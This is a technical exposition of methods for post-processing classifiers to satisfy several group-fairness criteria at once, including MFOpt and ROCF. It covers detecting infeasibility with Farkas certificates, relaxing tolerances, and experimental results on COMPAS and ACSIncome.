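As with the linear criteria, the best rule for each subproblem adds a correction to a person's score and selects the person if the total is above zero. The score here is the probability of a positive label minus 0.5. The corrections solve a convex optimisation problem. The rule can work with or without access to group membership. In practice, Celis and colleagues first estimate the joint distribution of features, groups and labels from a sample. They prove that a poor estimate raises the error rate by at most twice the distance between the estimated and true distributions.

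Celis and colleagues estimate that m criteria with a step of ε require around ε⁻ᵐ subproblems, so four criteria with a step of 0.01 would need about 100 million. The number grows this quickly because the method gives every criterion its own set of intervals, even linear criteria, which do not need them.

Jiang and Dobriban also note that the theory assumes the developer knows each person's true probability of a positive label. With a small sample, errors in estimating these probabilities can leave the constraints without any solution.

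### Moving people between score bins

Hsu and colleagues keep the non-convex constraint and use a solver that can handle it. Their method, MFOpt, sorts the scores into bins and optimizes the probabilities of moving a person from one bin to another, with one variable for each group and pair of bins. With 50 bins and two groups, there are 5,000 variables, regardless of how many people are in the data.

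The program minimises the average distance that scores move, subject to these constraints:

- For each group and starting bin, the probabilities of moving or staying add up to 1.
- A minimum share of each bin stays where it is. In the main experiments this was half.
- Nobody moves further than a set window, which ruled out moves of 13 bins or more.
- In every destination bin, the two groups may differ by at most a tolerance in four shares: the share of the whole group that lands there, the share of its positives, the share of its negatives, and the share of positives among the arrivals.
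- The share of positives must not fall from one bin to the next higher one.

The PPV of a single bin is the share of positives among the people who arrive in it. The limit on the PPV gap between groups and the ordering requirement are both non-convex. Multiplying out the fractions would give on the order of B³ products of unknowns for B bins. MFOpt reduces this to the order of B by adding two variables for each group and bin, the number of people who arrive (v) and the share of positives among them (t). The only remaining products are t·v, each of which must equal the number of positives who arrive. Predictive parity is then a simple limit on the difference between the two groups' values of t.

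MFOpt also removes the products by writing one factor of each in binary. A binary digit is 0 or 1, so its product with another variable is either 0 or that variable, which linear inequalities can express. About 17 digits give the precision of 0.00001 used in the experiments. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers handle these programs by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot beat the best solution so far. The solver also keeps a limit on how good any solution could be, so the developer knows how far from optimal the current one might be.

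Hsu and colleagues compared this approach with IPOPT, a standard solver that searches for a local optimum, on eight datasets with a limit of 10 minutes per run. They measured the quality of the new scores by AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The mixed-integer program reached 0.738 on COMPAS, compared with 0.514 for IPOPT, and 0.815 on a census task about health coverage, compared with 0.542. The gain was 0.03 on heart disease data and less than 0.001 on the other five datasets.

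The two large differences come from runs in which the local solver did not converge. Hsu and colleagues report in an appendix that this happened often on these two datasets, and that the solver's output then violated predictive parity heavily. They suspect that a large initial gap in predictive values was the cause, but did not establish this. The comparison therefore shows that the mixed-integer program is more reliable, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of local solutions in general. The global solver did not finish on COMPAS either, and after 10 minutes the lowest possible objective could still have been about 17 per cent below the one it had reached. Hsu and colleagues used the local solver for the 343 problems they solved to map the trade-offs between criteria.

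Fairness in every bin also differs from fairness of a yes-or-no decision. The main experiments used 50 bins and a tolerance of 0.03. If the bins hold equal numbers of people, each contains about 2 per cent of them, so the tolerance is larger than a bin's average share. Small gaps between groups in the same direction can add up over the bins above a threshold, so selection rates may differ by far more than 0.03. Hsu and colleagues note that the criteria for binary decisions are the special case with two bins.

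In that special case, Jiang and Dobriban object that MFOpt first thresholds each group at its median score and can only randomise those decisions. Random flipping cannot raise a group's PPV above that of the starting decisions unless it inverts them. If B's starting point in the example were (0.3, 0.8), where its PPV is 0.533, flipping could not raise it to the 0.682 available at the higher threshold.

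### ROCF: one fixed number and a linear program

Jiang and Dobriban's method, ROCF, first chooses each group's operating point and then determines individual decisions. For two groups, the first step requires choosing only four numbers.

ROCF needs a sample with known labels and groups. Within each group, it ranks people by score and computes the FPR and TPR of selecting the top person, the top two, and so on. These points trace the group's ROC curve, and ROCF keeps only the corners of its upper hull. It then describes any reachable operating point as a weighted average of the corners. Only the ranking matters at this stage, so the score need not be an accurate probability.

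The linear criteria enter as they did in Xian and Zhao's program, through a common value q that is itself a variable. For PPV, q would multiply the selection rate, which is another variable, so ROCF fixes q before solving. The requirement that a group's PPV lie within δ/2 of q becomes

(q − δ/2)·s ≤ π·TPR ≤ (q + δ/2)·s,

where s is π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR. Both inequalities are linear once q is a number. Jiang and Dobriban call q a centroid.

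On the ROC graph, the points with a given PPV form a straight line through (0,0), so the permitted points form a wedge with its tip there. Its edges have slopes

(1−π)/π · (q−δ/2)/(1−q+δ/2) and (1−π)/π · (q+δ/2)/(1−q−δ/2).

With q = 0.70 and δ = 0.05, the slopes range from 2.08 to 2.64 in A and from 4.85 to 6.15 in B. No point of B's hull lies above the line with slope 5, so B's wedge is usable only between slopes 4.85 and 5. At q = 0.71, B's wedge starts at a slope of 5.07, so it misses the hull.

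Lines of equal false omission rate (FOR) pass through (1,1), so the wedges for FOR parity have their tips there, while those for predictive parity have theirs at (0,0). Close to (0,0), the linear criteria are easy to meet together with predictive parity, as the rule that selects 22 people from each group showed. If some value of q gives wedges that overlap both hulls, a solution of this kind exists for every positive tolerance on the linear criteria. Adding FOR parity moves the operating points towards (1,1), which explains much of the difficulty of combining it with predictive parity.

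Selecting nobody would satisfy both these inequalities and the product form of predictive parity. ROCF excludes that solution by requiring a tiny positive FPR in each group (0.0000001 in the experiments). This prevents division by zero but does not guarantee a useful number of positive decisions.

For each q, the problem becomes a small linear program. In the example it has 11 variables, with a weight for each of the four corners in each group and a common value for each of the three linear criteria. ROCF solves it for every q on a grid and keeps the most accurate solution. Jiang and Dobriban prove that the best value over all q equals the optimum of the original non-convex problem, so the only loss comes from the spacing of the grid. They use 1,000 values of q for one ratio criterion. For predictive parity and FOR parity together, they use 100 values for each, which means solving 10,000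 programs.

With all four tolerances at 0.05, the search in the example goes as follows:

| q | Lowest PPV allowed | Highest PPV allowed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.618 |
| 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.656 |
| 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.673 |
| 0.707 | 0.682 | 0.732 | 0.675 |
| 0.71 | 0.685 | 0.735 | No solution |

The best value of q is at the limit of what B's score can support. A grid of 1,000 values comes close enough to that limit to lose at most about 0.0003 in accuracy, while a grid of 100 could lose 0.003. If no q on the grid gives a solution, ROCF widens the tolerances.

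### The example with four tolerances at 0.05

The optimum puts A at about (0.108, 0.296) and B at about (0.069, 0.346), with an accuracy of 0.675. A nearby pair, A at (0.10, 0.26) and B at (0.06, 0.30), also meets all four tolerances. Its accuracy is 0.664, and its rounder numbers are easier to follow by hand.

| Rule | Accuracy | Gap in s | Gap in TPR | Gap in FPR | Gap in PPV | Gap in FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
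| No constraint | 0.765 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| Three linear criteria | 0.737 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Four criteria, optimum | 0.675 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Four criteria, round numbers | 0.664 | 0.048 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.21 |

Adding predictive parity to the three linear criteria lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points, more than twice the loss from the three together. It also reduces the number of positive decisions. The three-criterion rule selects 300 people from group A and 250 from group B, while the round-number rule, which adds predictive parity, selects 180 and 132.

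B's point lies on the boundary of its hull, but A's is well inside. A has a PPV of 0.833 at its top score level, and B can do no better than 0.682, so A's PPV has to come down. Moving down A's score levels until its PPV reached 0.732 would select 53 per cent of the group, far more than B's selection rate allows. The four tolerances together therefore force the post-processing to keep the number selected from A small and accept worse candidates.

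Equalising PPV moves the gap between the groups to the people refused, as the identity linking the base rate to PPV and FOR implies. Under the round-number rule, 370 of the 820 people refused in A (45 per cent) have a positive label, compared with 210 of the 868 refused in B (24 per cent).

The threshold rule that Celis and colleagues derive also fails when the optimum lies inside the hull. Their corrected score gives each operating point in A a total value that is linear in TPR and FPR. A linear function has its maximum inside a region only if it is constant there, so at such an optimum everyone in A has a corrected score of zero. A rule that selects only people with scores above zero would reject the whole group, and reaching the right operating point depends entirely on how the rule treats ties. Finer scores would not help, because this happens regardless of the number of score levels.

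### Building a rule that reaches the chosen point

Once the program has chosen the operating points, ROCF turns them into decisions for individual people. For each group, it starts from a base rule on the boundary of the group's hull, which is a threshold or a mixture of two neighbouring thresholds, and adds enough randomness to match the group's target rates. TPR⁰ and FPR⁰ are the base rule's rates, and TPR and FPR are the target rates.

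One construction, called AntiDiagonal, mixes the base rule with a coin. With probability λ, it ignores the base decision and tosses a coin that selects the person with probability p. The new rates are

TPR = (1−λ)·TPR⁰ + λp and FPR = (1−λ)·FPR⁰ + λp.

Subtracting one from the other removes p, which gives

λ = 1 − (TPR−FPR)/(TPR⁰−FPR⁰) and p = [FPR − (1−λ)·FPR⁰]/λ.

For group A, the base is the threshold at (0.1, 0.5) and the target is (0.10, 0.26). Then λ = 1 − 0.16/0.4 = 0.6 and p = (0.10 − 0.04)/0.6 = 0.1. The method therefore ignores the score for a random 60 per cent of the group, selecting each of them with probability 0.1, and applies the threshold to the rest.

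The other construction, LabelFlipping, looks at the base decision before randomising. It keeps a yes with probability p₁ and turns a no into a yes with probability p₀:

TPR = p₁·TPR⁰ + p₀·(1−TPR⁰) and FPR = p₁·FPR⁰ + p₀·(1−FPR⁰).

The solution is

p₁ − p₀ = (TPR−FPR)/(TPR⁰−FPR⁰) and p₀ = FPR − (p₁−p₀)·FPR⁰.

In the example, p₁ − p₀ is 0.4, so p₀ = 0.06 and p₁ = 0.46. As with the coin, each person at A's top level has a 46 per cent chance of a yes, and everyone else in A has a 6 per cent chance.

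The rule accepts 138 of the 300 people at A's top level and 42 of the 700 below it. Of the 162 people refused at the top level, 83 per cent are positive, compared with about 36 per cent of the 42 accepted from below. B's target lies on the hull's edge, so its rule doesn't have to include a coin flip that ignores the score. Each person at B's top level has a 60 per cent chance of being accepted, and nobody else in B is accepted.

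Different selection rules can reach the same operating point. Selecting 31 per cent of A's top level, 34 per cent of its middle level and nobody at the bottom would also put A at (0.10, 0.26). This rule avoids accepting people with the lowest scores, but it gives people in the middle level a slightly higher chance of selection than those at the top. Jiang and Dobriban leave the choice of rule to the developer and offer one standard for making it, which is to change as few decisions as possible.

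### What the intervention rate measures

The intervention rate is the share of people whose final decision differs from that of the base rule. With s for the base rule's selection rate, it is

λ·[s(1−p) + (1−s)p] for the coin, and s(1−p₁) + (1−s)p₀ for flipping.

For A, with the base at (0.1, 0.5), s is 0.3 and both formulas give 0.204. But ROCF searches along each edge of the hull for the base rule with the lowest intervention rate. Here it finds (0.043, 0.213), a rule that gives each person at the top level a 43 per cent chance of a yes. The developer then only has to turn 6 per cent of the noes into yeses, and the intervention rate falls to 0.052.

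The final rule has not changed. Each person at A's top level still has a 46 per cent chance, and everyone else has a 6 per cent chance. The rate fell because the reference point moved closer to the target. B's rate is zero for the same reason, since its target is itself a mixture of thresholds. Even so, 88 of the 220 people in B whom the original classifier selected are no longer selected.

The new rule changes 512 of the original classifier's 2,000 decisions, or about 26 per cent, although the average intervention rate for the two groups is below 3 per cent. In group A, the original classifier selected everyone at the top and middle levels. The new rule refuses 162 people at the top level and 235 at the middle level, and accepts 27 from the bottom, which makes 424 changed decisions out of 1,000. The other 88 are in group B.

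The search can choose a rule that changes more of the original decisions than necessary. With the original classifier's point for A, (0.3, 0.8), as the base, LabelFlipping keeps 32.4 per cent of the yeses and turns 0.4 per cent of the noes into yeses. This rule reaches the same target and changes 374 decisions in A, 50 fewer than the rule ROCF chooses, but the search rejects it because its intervention rate is 0.374.

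Jiang and Dobriban report low intervention rates, about 6 per cent on COMPAS and 3 per cent on census income data. These rates measure how much randomness the method adds to a threshold rule. To find out how many people's decisions would change, an organisation has to compare the final rule with the classifier it already uses. Jiang and Dobriban also note that their constructions may randomise anyone's decision, and they suggest designing versions that randomise decisions for only part of the population.

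## How can a method detect that no solution exists and relax the tolerances least?

If we add FOR parity to the previous section's four criteria and keep every tolerance at 0.05, the example has no solution, as the base-rate identity showed. A program without that identity built in must detect the conflict from the constraints themselves. If it then relaxes the tolerances, someone must decide how to measure which relaxation is least.

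### Proving that a linear program has no solution

One valid solution proves that a problem is solvable. If a linear program has no solution, there is always a short proof of this, which adds up the constraints to reach a contradiction. The contradiction excludes all of the infinitely many candidates at once.

The clinic from an earlier section is a small case. It can treat 500 of the 2,000 patients and must treat at least half of the sick in each group. Its score obeys the limits of the ROC hull, one of which is TPR ≤ 5·FPR. Multiply each constraint by the number in the last column and add them all up:

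| Constraint | Written as "left ≤ right" | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 500·TPR_A + 500·FPR_A + 300·TPR_B + 700·FPR_B ≤ 500 | 1 |
| Hull, group A | TPR_A − 5·FPR_A ≤ 0 | 100 |
| Hull, group B | TPR_B − 5·FPR_B ≤ 0 | 140 |
| Minimum, group A | −TPR_A ≤ −0.5 | 600 |
| Minimum, group B | −TPR_B ≤ −0.5 | 440 |

Every variable on the left cancels, and the right side sums to 500 − 300 − 220 = −20. The constraints together imply 0 ≤ −20, so no rule can satisfy them all.

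Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a linear program has no solution. Andersen (2013), in *How to use Farkas' lemma to say something important about infeasible linear problems*, states it for a program with constraints Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The program is infeasible if and only if some vector y satisfies bᵀy > 0 and Aᵀy ≤ 0. Such a y rules out any solution x, because yᵀAx would have to be at most zero (since x ≥ 0 and Aᵀy ≤ 0) and also equal yᵀb, which is positive. The vector y is called a certificate of infeasibility, and anyone can check it with simple arithmetic, without trusting the solver that found it.

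The multipliers also show which constraints conflict. If a constraint's multiplier is zero, the certificate remains valid without it. If the clinic also had a demographic-parity tolerance of 0.10, the multiplier on that constraint would be zero, because the selection rates at the two minimums (0.30 and 0.22) are only 0.08 apart. Loosening that tolerance would not make a solution possible.

For the constraints that do take part, each multiplier gives the amount that relaxing the constraint by one unit adds to the right-hand side. One more place adds 1, and lowering group A's minimum by 0.01 adds 6. The clinic can remove the shortfall of 20 by finding 20 places or by lowering both minimums from 0.50 to about 0.48. Andersen's rule is that a repair must change the problem at least enough to invalidate the certificate. He also warns against the common habit of inferring the cause from the unfinished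 solution that a solver leaves behind, because with modern algorithms that solution is fairly arbitrary.

Invalidating one certificate may not be enough. *Debugging infeasibility*, part of the manual for the commercial solver MOSEK, notes that the repaired problem may still be infeasible for a different reason. This happens in the five-criterion example.

### Ratio criteria need a proof for every centroid

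ROCF has to fix the centroids of the ratio criteria before it has a linear program to solve, so a certificate of infeasibility covers only one choice of centroids. ROCF can conclude that the whole problem is infeasible only if the linear program is infeasible at every point on its grid.

Some of these certificates are simple. In the four-criterion search, a PPV centroid of 0.71 failed because B's TPR had to be at least 5.07 times its FPR, while the hull allows at most 5 times. Together, these limits require 0.07·FPR_B ≤ 0, which an FPR of zero satisfies. The contradiction therefore needs a third constraint, the tiny positive lower bound that ROCF puts on every group's FPR.

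With all five criteria, one argument covers every pair of centroids at once. Let p be the centroid for PPV and r the centroid for FOR, with p above r. The upper limits on A's PPV and FOR, each multiplied by 1 and added, give

π_A ≤ (p − r)·s_A + r + 0.025,

and the lower limits for B give

π_B ≥ (p − r)·s_B + r − 0.025.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.20 ≤ (p − r)(s_A − s_B) + 0.05. Demographic parity, with multiplier p − r, limits the right-hand side to 0.05·(p − r) + 0.05, which is at most 0.10, contradicting the 0.20. If p is below r, the opposite demographic-parity limit also gives a bound of 0.10. This is the base-rate identity written as a certificate of infeasibility. The multipliers on equal opportunity, predictive equality and the hulls are zero.

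Unless an argument rules out solutions between grid points, a failed grid search is weaker evidence of infeasibility than a certificate. With two ratio criteria and a tolerance of 0.05, ROCF tries 100 values for each centroid, spaced about 0.01 apart. A rule whose PPV gap is almost exactly 0.05 fits only centroids in a very narrow window, which can fall between two grid points. If all 10,000 programs fail, this shows only that no rule keeps both ratio gaps below about 0.04.

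MFOpt can also sometimes detect that no solution exists before solving the full problem. Hsu and colleagues first solve smaller linear programs that leave out the predictive-parity constraint. If one of these has no solution, neither does the full problem, because adding a constraint cannot create solutions. If they all have solutions, the full problem may still have none, and the mixed-integer solver has to check.

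### Finding a smallest set of clashing criteria

A certificate identifies the constraints in one contradiction. Someone deciding which criteria to reconsider may prefer an irreducible infeasible subset, a set of constraints that has no solution but gains one if any member is removed. *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) describes a simple way to find one, the deletion filter. It removes each constraint in turn and tests whether the remaining constraints have a solution. If they do, it puts the constraint back; otherwise, it leaves the constraint out.

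In the five-criterion example, the result depends on the order of testing:

- Testing equal opportunity and predictive equality first removes both, and leaves demographic parity, predictive parity and FOR parity.
- Testing demographic parity first, then equal opportunity, removes both of those, and leaves predictive equality, predictive parity and FOR parity.

The second set conflicts because of this particular score. By the identity, the selection rates must differ by at least 0.306 to keep the gaps in PPV and FOR within 0.05. But the hulls allow a difference of at most 0.30 if the false positive rates may differ by only 0.05.

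A developer who drops demographic parity after seeing the first set of conflicting criteria still has an infeasible problem. Predictive parity and FOR parity belong to every such set, because dropping either one makes the problem feasible. The four-criterion rule from the previous section is a solution without FOR parity, and the rule that refuses 45 people from each group is a solution without predictive parity.

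### ROCF's feasibility guard

Jiang and Dobriban do not look for the cause. When the search over centroids fails, their method multiplies every tolerance by the same factor α and looks for the smallest α that gives a solution. They call this a feasibility guard. It works as follows:

1. Take the most accurate classifier without fairness constraints and measure its gap on each criterion. Divide each gap by its tolerance. The largest of these ratios, or 1 if they are all smaller, is the upper end of the search interval. The lower end is 1.
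2. Run the full search at the requested tolerances, α = 1. If there is a solution, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, run the full search at the midpoint of the interval. If it finds a solution, store it and make the midpoint the new upper end. If it finds none, make the midpoint the new lower end.
4. Repeat step 3 until the ends are at most 0.01 apart. Return the upper end and the classifier stored for it.

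A solution exists at the upper end of the search interval because the unconstrained classifier meets every scaled tolerance there. Halving the interval works because feasibility is monotone in α. If a pair of operating points keeps every gap within α times its tolerance, it also does so for any larger α. A single threshold therefore separates the infeasible values of α from the feasible ones.

Monotonicity and the feasibility of the upper end can both fail. A fixed grid of centroids preserves monotonicity, since each centroid's wedge only widens as α grows. But the range of useful centroids, from δ/2 to 1 − δ/2, depends on the tolerance. If a program rebuilds the grid for each α, it can find a solution at one value and miss it at a slightly larger one because the solution falls between grid points. The upper end can fail when the most accurate rule selects nobody in some group. This happens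 in a group with a base rate of 0.1 and the example's score, where only 36 per cent of the top level is positive. PPV is then undefined in that group, so the unconstrained classifier can no longer be used to prove that the upper end is feasible.

### The example with five tolerances at 0.05

The unconstrained classifier has gaps of 0.33, 0.30, 0.20, 0.045 and 0.030. Dividing these by 0.05 gives 6.6, 6, 4, 0.91 and 0.6, so the search runs over α from 1 to 6.6. Nine halvings would leave an interval of 0.0109, which is just too wide for the search to stop, so it takes ten. The table is based on an exact feasibility test at each step.

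| Step | α | Tolerance | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.800 | 0.190 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.400 | 0.120 | No |
| 3 | 3.100 | 0.155 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.750 | 0.1375 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.575 | 0.1288 | No |
| 6 | 2.663 | 0.1331 | No |
| 7 | 2.706 | 0.1353 | No |
| 8 | 2.728 | 0.1364 | Yes |
| 9 | 2.717 | 0.1359 | No |
| 10 | 2.723 | 0.1361 | No |

Hand calculation confirms the range. The bound derived earlier requires a common tolerance of at least 0.134, so α is at least 2.69. Putting A at (0.195, 0.63) and B at (0.145, 0.5675) gives gaps of at most 0.141, so α is at most 2.82. The guard ends near A at (0.117, 0.525) and B at (0.084, 0.42), where the selection rates, PPVs and FORs all differ by about 0.136.

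Ten halvings and the first attempt make 11 full searches. With two ratio criteria, that means 110,000 small linear programs.

### How minimal is the smallest α?

Jiang and Dobriban describe the result as a minimal relaxation of the tolerances. It is minimal among relaxations that multiply all the tolerances by one number. Other relaxations can be better for a developer, as the example shows:

| What the developer loosens | A (FPR, TPR) | B (FPR, TPR) | Accuracy | Gap in s | Gap in TPR | Gap in FPR | Gap in PPV | Gap in FOR |
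|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, α = 2.73 | (0.117, 0.525) | (0.084, 0.42) | 0.736 | 0.136 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| All five, α = 2.82 | (0.195, 0.63) | (0.145, 0.5675) | 0.743 | 0.141 | 0.063 | 0.05 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| All except equalized odds | (0.21, 0.64) | (0.16, 0.59) | 0.740 | 0.136 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Only FOR parity | (0.108, 0.296) | (0.069, 0.346) | 0.675 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

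The third row keeps the gaps in both error rates within the 0.05 the developer asked for. It is 0.004 worse on predictive parity and FOR parity than the guard's solution, but slightly more accurate. The guard doesn't find this solution because it loosens every tolerance, even the one for equal opportunity, although that constraint had a multiplier of zero in the certificate. With that tolerance loosened, the search returns a solution whose TPR gap is twice what the developer allowed.

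The first two rows differ by about 3 per cent in α, but the second classifier selects 178 more people (412 from A and 272 from B, compared with 321 and 185). At the smallest feasible α, there are hardly any rules left to choose from, so accuracy has almost no influence on which one the guard returns. A developer could rerun the search at a few slightly larger values of α before accepting that rule.

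The last row loosens FOR parity alone. By the identity, its tolerance must then be at least 0.175, and the four-criterion solution already achieves 0.21. Loosening demographic parity alone does not work at any tolerance, for the reason the deletion filter found.

Scaling a tolerance of zero leaves it at zero. If a developer demands exact demographic parity, predictive parity and FOR parity, no α helps, and step 1 of the guard divides by zero. A very small tolerance is almost as strict as zero but keeps the search working. With 0.001 for demographic parity and 0.05 for the other four criteria, α is close to 4. The selection rates stay within 0.004 of each other, and nearly all the relaxation goes to PPV and FOR, which have gaps of about 0.2. The proportions between the original tolerances therefore determine how the relaxation is divided among the criteria, even if the developer didn't intend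 this.

The grid also affects the α that the guard returns. In the example, the smallest α leaves ratio gaps almost equal to the tolerance, so the centroids must be nearly exact. With 100 points per centroid, the search is certain to find a solution at any α of about 2.85 or more, wherever the grid points lie. Below that, success may depend on their position, so the guard returns a value between about 2.72 and 2.86.

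The smallest share of people that a rule must select can also determine on its own whether a problem counts as infeasible, and a user of the software may never see that number. A rule that selects almost nobody can meet the four criteria other than FOR parity at any positive tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.005, one solution selects 18 people of 1,000 from A and 13 from B. ROCF's tiny floor on the FPR does not prevent this, so ROCF does not flag the problem as infeasible. If the developer instead requires that at least 10 per cent of each group get a positive decision, the smallest common tolerance is about 0.034, and a developer who asked for 0.02 would get an α of 1.7.

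The solver proves only that no rule meets the tolerances on the post-processing sample, given that sample's base rates. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error of the base-rate gap is about 0.02, so a sample could easily show a gap of 0.16 or 0.24 instead of 0.20. The lower bound on α would then move from 2.69 to about 2.1 or 3.2. Hsu and colleagues advise choosing a demographic-parity tolerance larger than the sampling error, which is on the order of one over the square root of the group's size, or about 0.03 here.

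Numerical error adds to this. MOSEK warns that a solver may wrongly call a barely feasible problem infeasible, and bisection leads to such problems by design. In the example, an error in the last few steps does little harm because they change the tolerance by less than 0.001, too little for a developer to notice. Still, the reported α should not be read to two decimal places.

### Other ways to share out the relaxation

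Jiang and Dobriban do not consider loosening the tolerances by different amounts, because the right trade-off depends on the application. The general optimisation literature offers several rules for doing so. Chinneck lists definitions of the "best fix" for an infeasible problem, including changing the fewest constraints and changing them by the smallest total amount.

If all the criteria are linear, the guard can find the smallest workable α without bisection. The tolerances δ are constants, so α·δ is linear in α, and a single linear program can minimise α, the largest ratio of a gap to its tolerance. Linear criteria alone always have a solution, though it may be useless, so this program matters when another requirement, such as a minimum accuracy, causes the conflict. Suppose the developer wants demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality within 0.05 and an accuracy of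 at least 0.74. The best accuracy at 0.05 is 0.737. The program returns α = 1.6, a tolerance of 0.08, with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.5 in both groups. Because these rates are equal, only the gap in selection rates uses the extra tolerance. A ratio criterion would multiply α by the selection rate and make the program nonlinear, so the guard would have to fix α before each attempt.

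Another approach, elastic programming, gives each constraint a slack variable, the amount by which the solution may exceed the constraint's limit, and minimises the total violation. The Gurobi solver's documentation, *Infeasibility Analysis*, lists three ways to measure this total: the sum of the violations, the sum of their squares, and the number of constraints violated. Each violation can have its own penalty.

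Minimising the plain sum of the slacks gives a poor result in the example. By the identity, a unit of slack on FOR parity covers (1 − s_A) of a unit of the base-rate gap, a unit on predictive parity covers s_A, and a unit on demographic parity covers at most 0.49. The sum is therefore smallest when the classifier selects almost nobody and all the slack is on FOR parity, or when it selects almost everybody and all the slack is on predictive parity. In both cases the total is about 0.14, compared with 0.31 for the guard's solution. Minimising the number of violations has the same weakness, since changing one tolerance is enough. Minimising the sum of squares penalises large violations more and so spreads the slack over several criteria.

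Gurobi can also work in two stages. It first finds the smallest total violation, then optimises the original objective while keeping the total violation within that minimum. In the example, the second stage would look for the most accurate of the very few rules with the smallest total slack.

A developer who regards some criteria as mandatory and others as negotiable can rank them in strict order of priority. The program then minimises the violation of the most important criterion, fixes it at that value, and moves on to the next. Suppose FOR parity comes last and the other four tolerances are mandatory. The smallest possible FOR gap is then about 0.19, from a rule that selects 79 people of 1,000 from A and 29 from B, with an accuracy of 0.623. If accuracy ranks above FOR parity instead, the result is the four-criterion rule, which raises accuracy to 0.675 but widens the FOR gap to 0.21.

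In a support thread, *Constraint Relaxation*, a user asked for a priority order (mandatory, high, medium, low). Eli Towle of Gurobi replied that unequal penalties can achieve it. Penalties enforce a strict order only if the penalty at each level outweighs all the penalties below it combined. Otherwise the solver will violate a higher-priority criterion whenever that reduces the lower penalties enough.

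Hsu and colleagues solve the problem for seven values of each of three tolerances and keep the solutions that no other solution beats on every count, so the developer can compare them before choosing. On census data about health insurance, one solution has an AUC of 0.7434 and tolerances of 0.0123 for demographic parity, 0.018 for equalized odds and 0.0123 for predictive parity. Another lowers the predictive-parity tolerance to 0.0067, with the other two unchanged, and has an AUC of 0.7422. They found no solution that lowered the AUC in exchange for a tighter tolerance on demographic parity alone.

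They also suggest using the map to compare models. For each model, the developer finds the solution with an acceptable AUC whose three tolerances are closest to zero in Euclidean distance, then prefers the model with the shorter distance. This rule, too, weighs the criteria, since it treats a gap of 0.05 in PPV as equal to a gap of 0.05 in selection rates. The maps are computed with a local solver to save time, so an empty place on the grid may mean that the solver missed an existing solution.

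A map is useful when people have not yet agreed on their priorities, but the number of problems to solve grows quickly with the number of criteria. Seven values for each of five criteria would mean 16,807 problems. If ROCF solved them, each would need its own search over centroids.

### Returning no classifier

All these rules produce a classifier, but the Seldonian algorithms proposed by Thomas et al. (2019) may not. The user defines undesirable behaviour as one or more functions that should not exceed zero. For a fairness criterion, such a function could be the gap minus its tolerance. The algorithm must keep each function at or below zero with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95 per cent. If it cannot find a rule that does so, it reports that it found no solution.

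The central step is a safety test. It uses data to compute a high-confidence upper bound on each function, as the University of Massachusetts tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains. The algorithm returns a candidate only if it passes the test for every function.

This test is stricter than the one in ROCF, which checks only whether the gaps in the sample are within the tolerances. The three-criterion rule from the example has a gap in selection rates exactly equal to its tolerance of 0.05. With 1,000 people per group in the safety data, the upper bound on that gap would be about 0.083 by a normal approximation, so the rule would fail. To pass, it would need a measured gap of at most about 0.017. A Seldonian algorithm can therefore return nothing even when a fair rule exists, because there are too few data to confirm that the rule is fair.

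The guard returns α with its classifier, so the user can also reject the result. For example, a developer could decide in advance to send any classifier with α above 1.2 to the people who chose the tolerances instead of deploying it. In the five-criterion example, this limit would stop a classifier whose tolerances are nearly three times those requested.

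## How well do these methods work on real data?

Jiang and Dobriban tested ROCF, their method for combining ratio and linear criteria, on two datasets, COMPAS and ACSIncome. Their version of COMPAS covers 5,278 Black and white defendants. ACSIncome covers 1,664,500 people from the 2018 American Community Survey, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. They divided ACSIncome into two groups by sex in one experiment and into five groups by race in another.

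In each run they trained a small neural network on 30 per cent of the data, chose the post-processing rule on another 35 per cent, and measured accuracy and fairness gaps on the remaining 35 per cent. They repeated this with 50 random seeds and report averages and standard deviations. They also ran ROCF's search directly on the test data. This "oracle" can't be used in practice because it needs the test labels in advance, but it shows the best result that the same scores allow.

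### Four criteria at a tolerance of 0.05

The first experiment limited the gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV to 0.05. The table gives the average gaps on the test data. LinearPost, from Xian and Zhao, limited only the selection-rate gap.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Gap in s | Gap in TPR | Gap in FPR | Gap in PPV | Gap in FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no constraint | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
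| COMPAS, LinearPost | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS, ROCF | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, oracle | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| ACSIncome by sex, no constraint | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ACSIncome by sex, LinearPost | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ACSIncome by sex, ROCF | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
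| ACSIncome by race, no constraint | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ACSIncome by race, LinearPost | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| ACSIncome by race, ROCF | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

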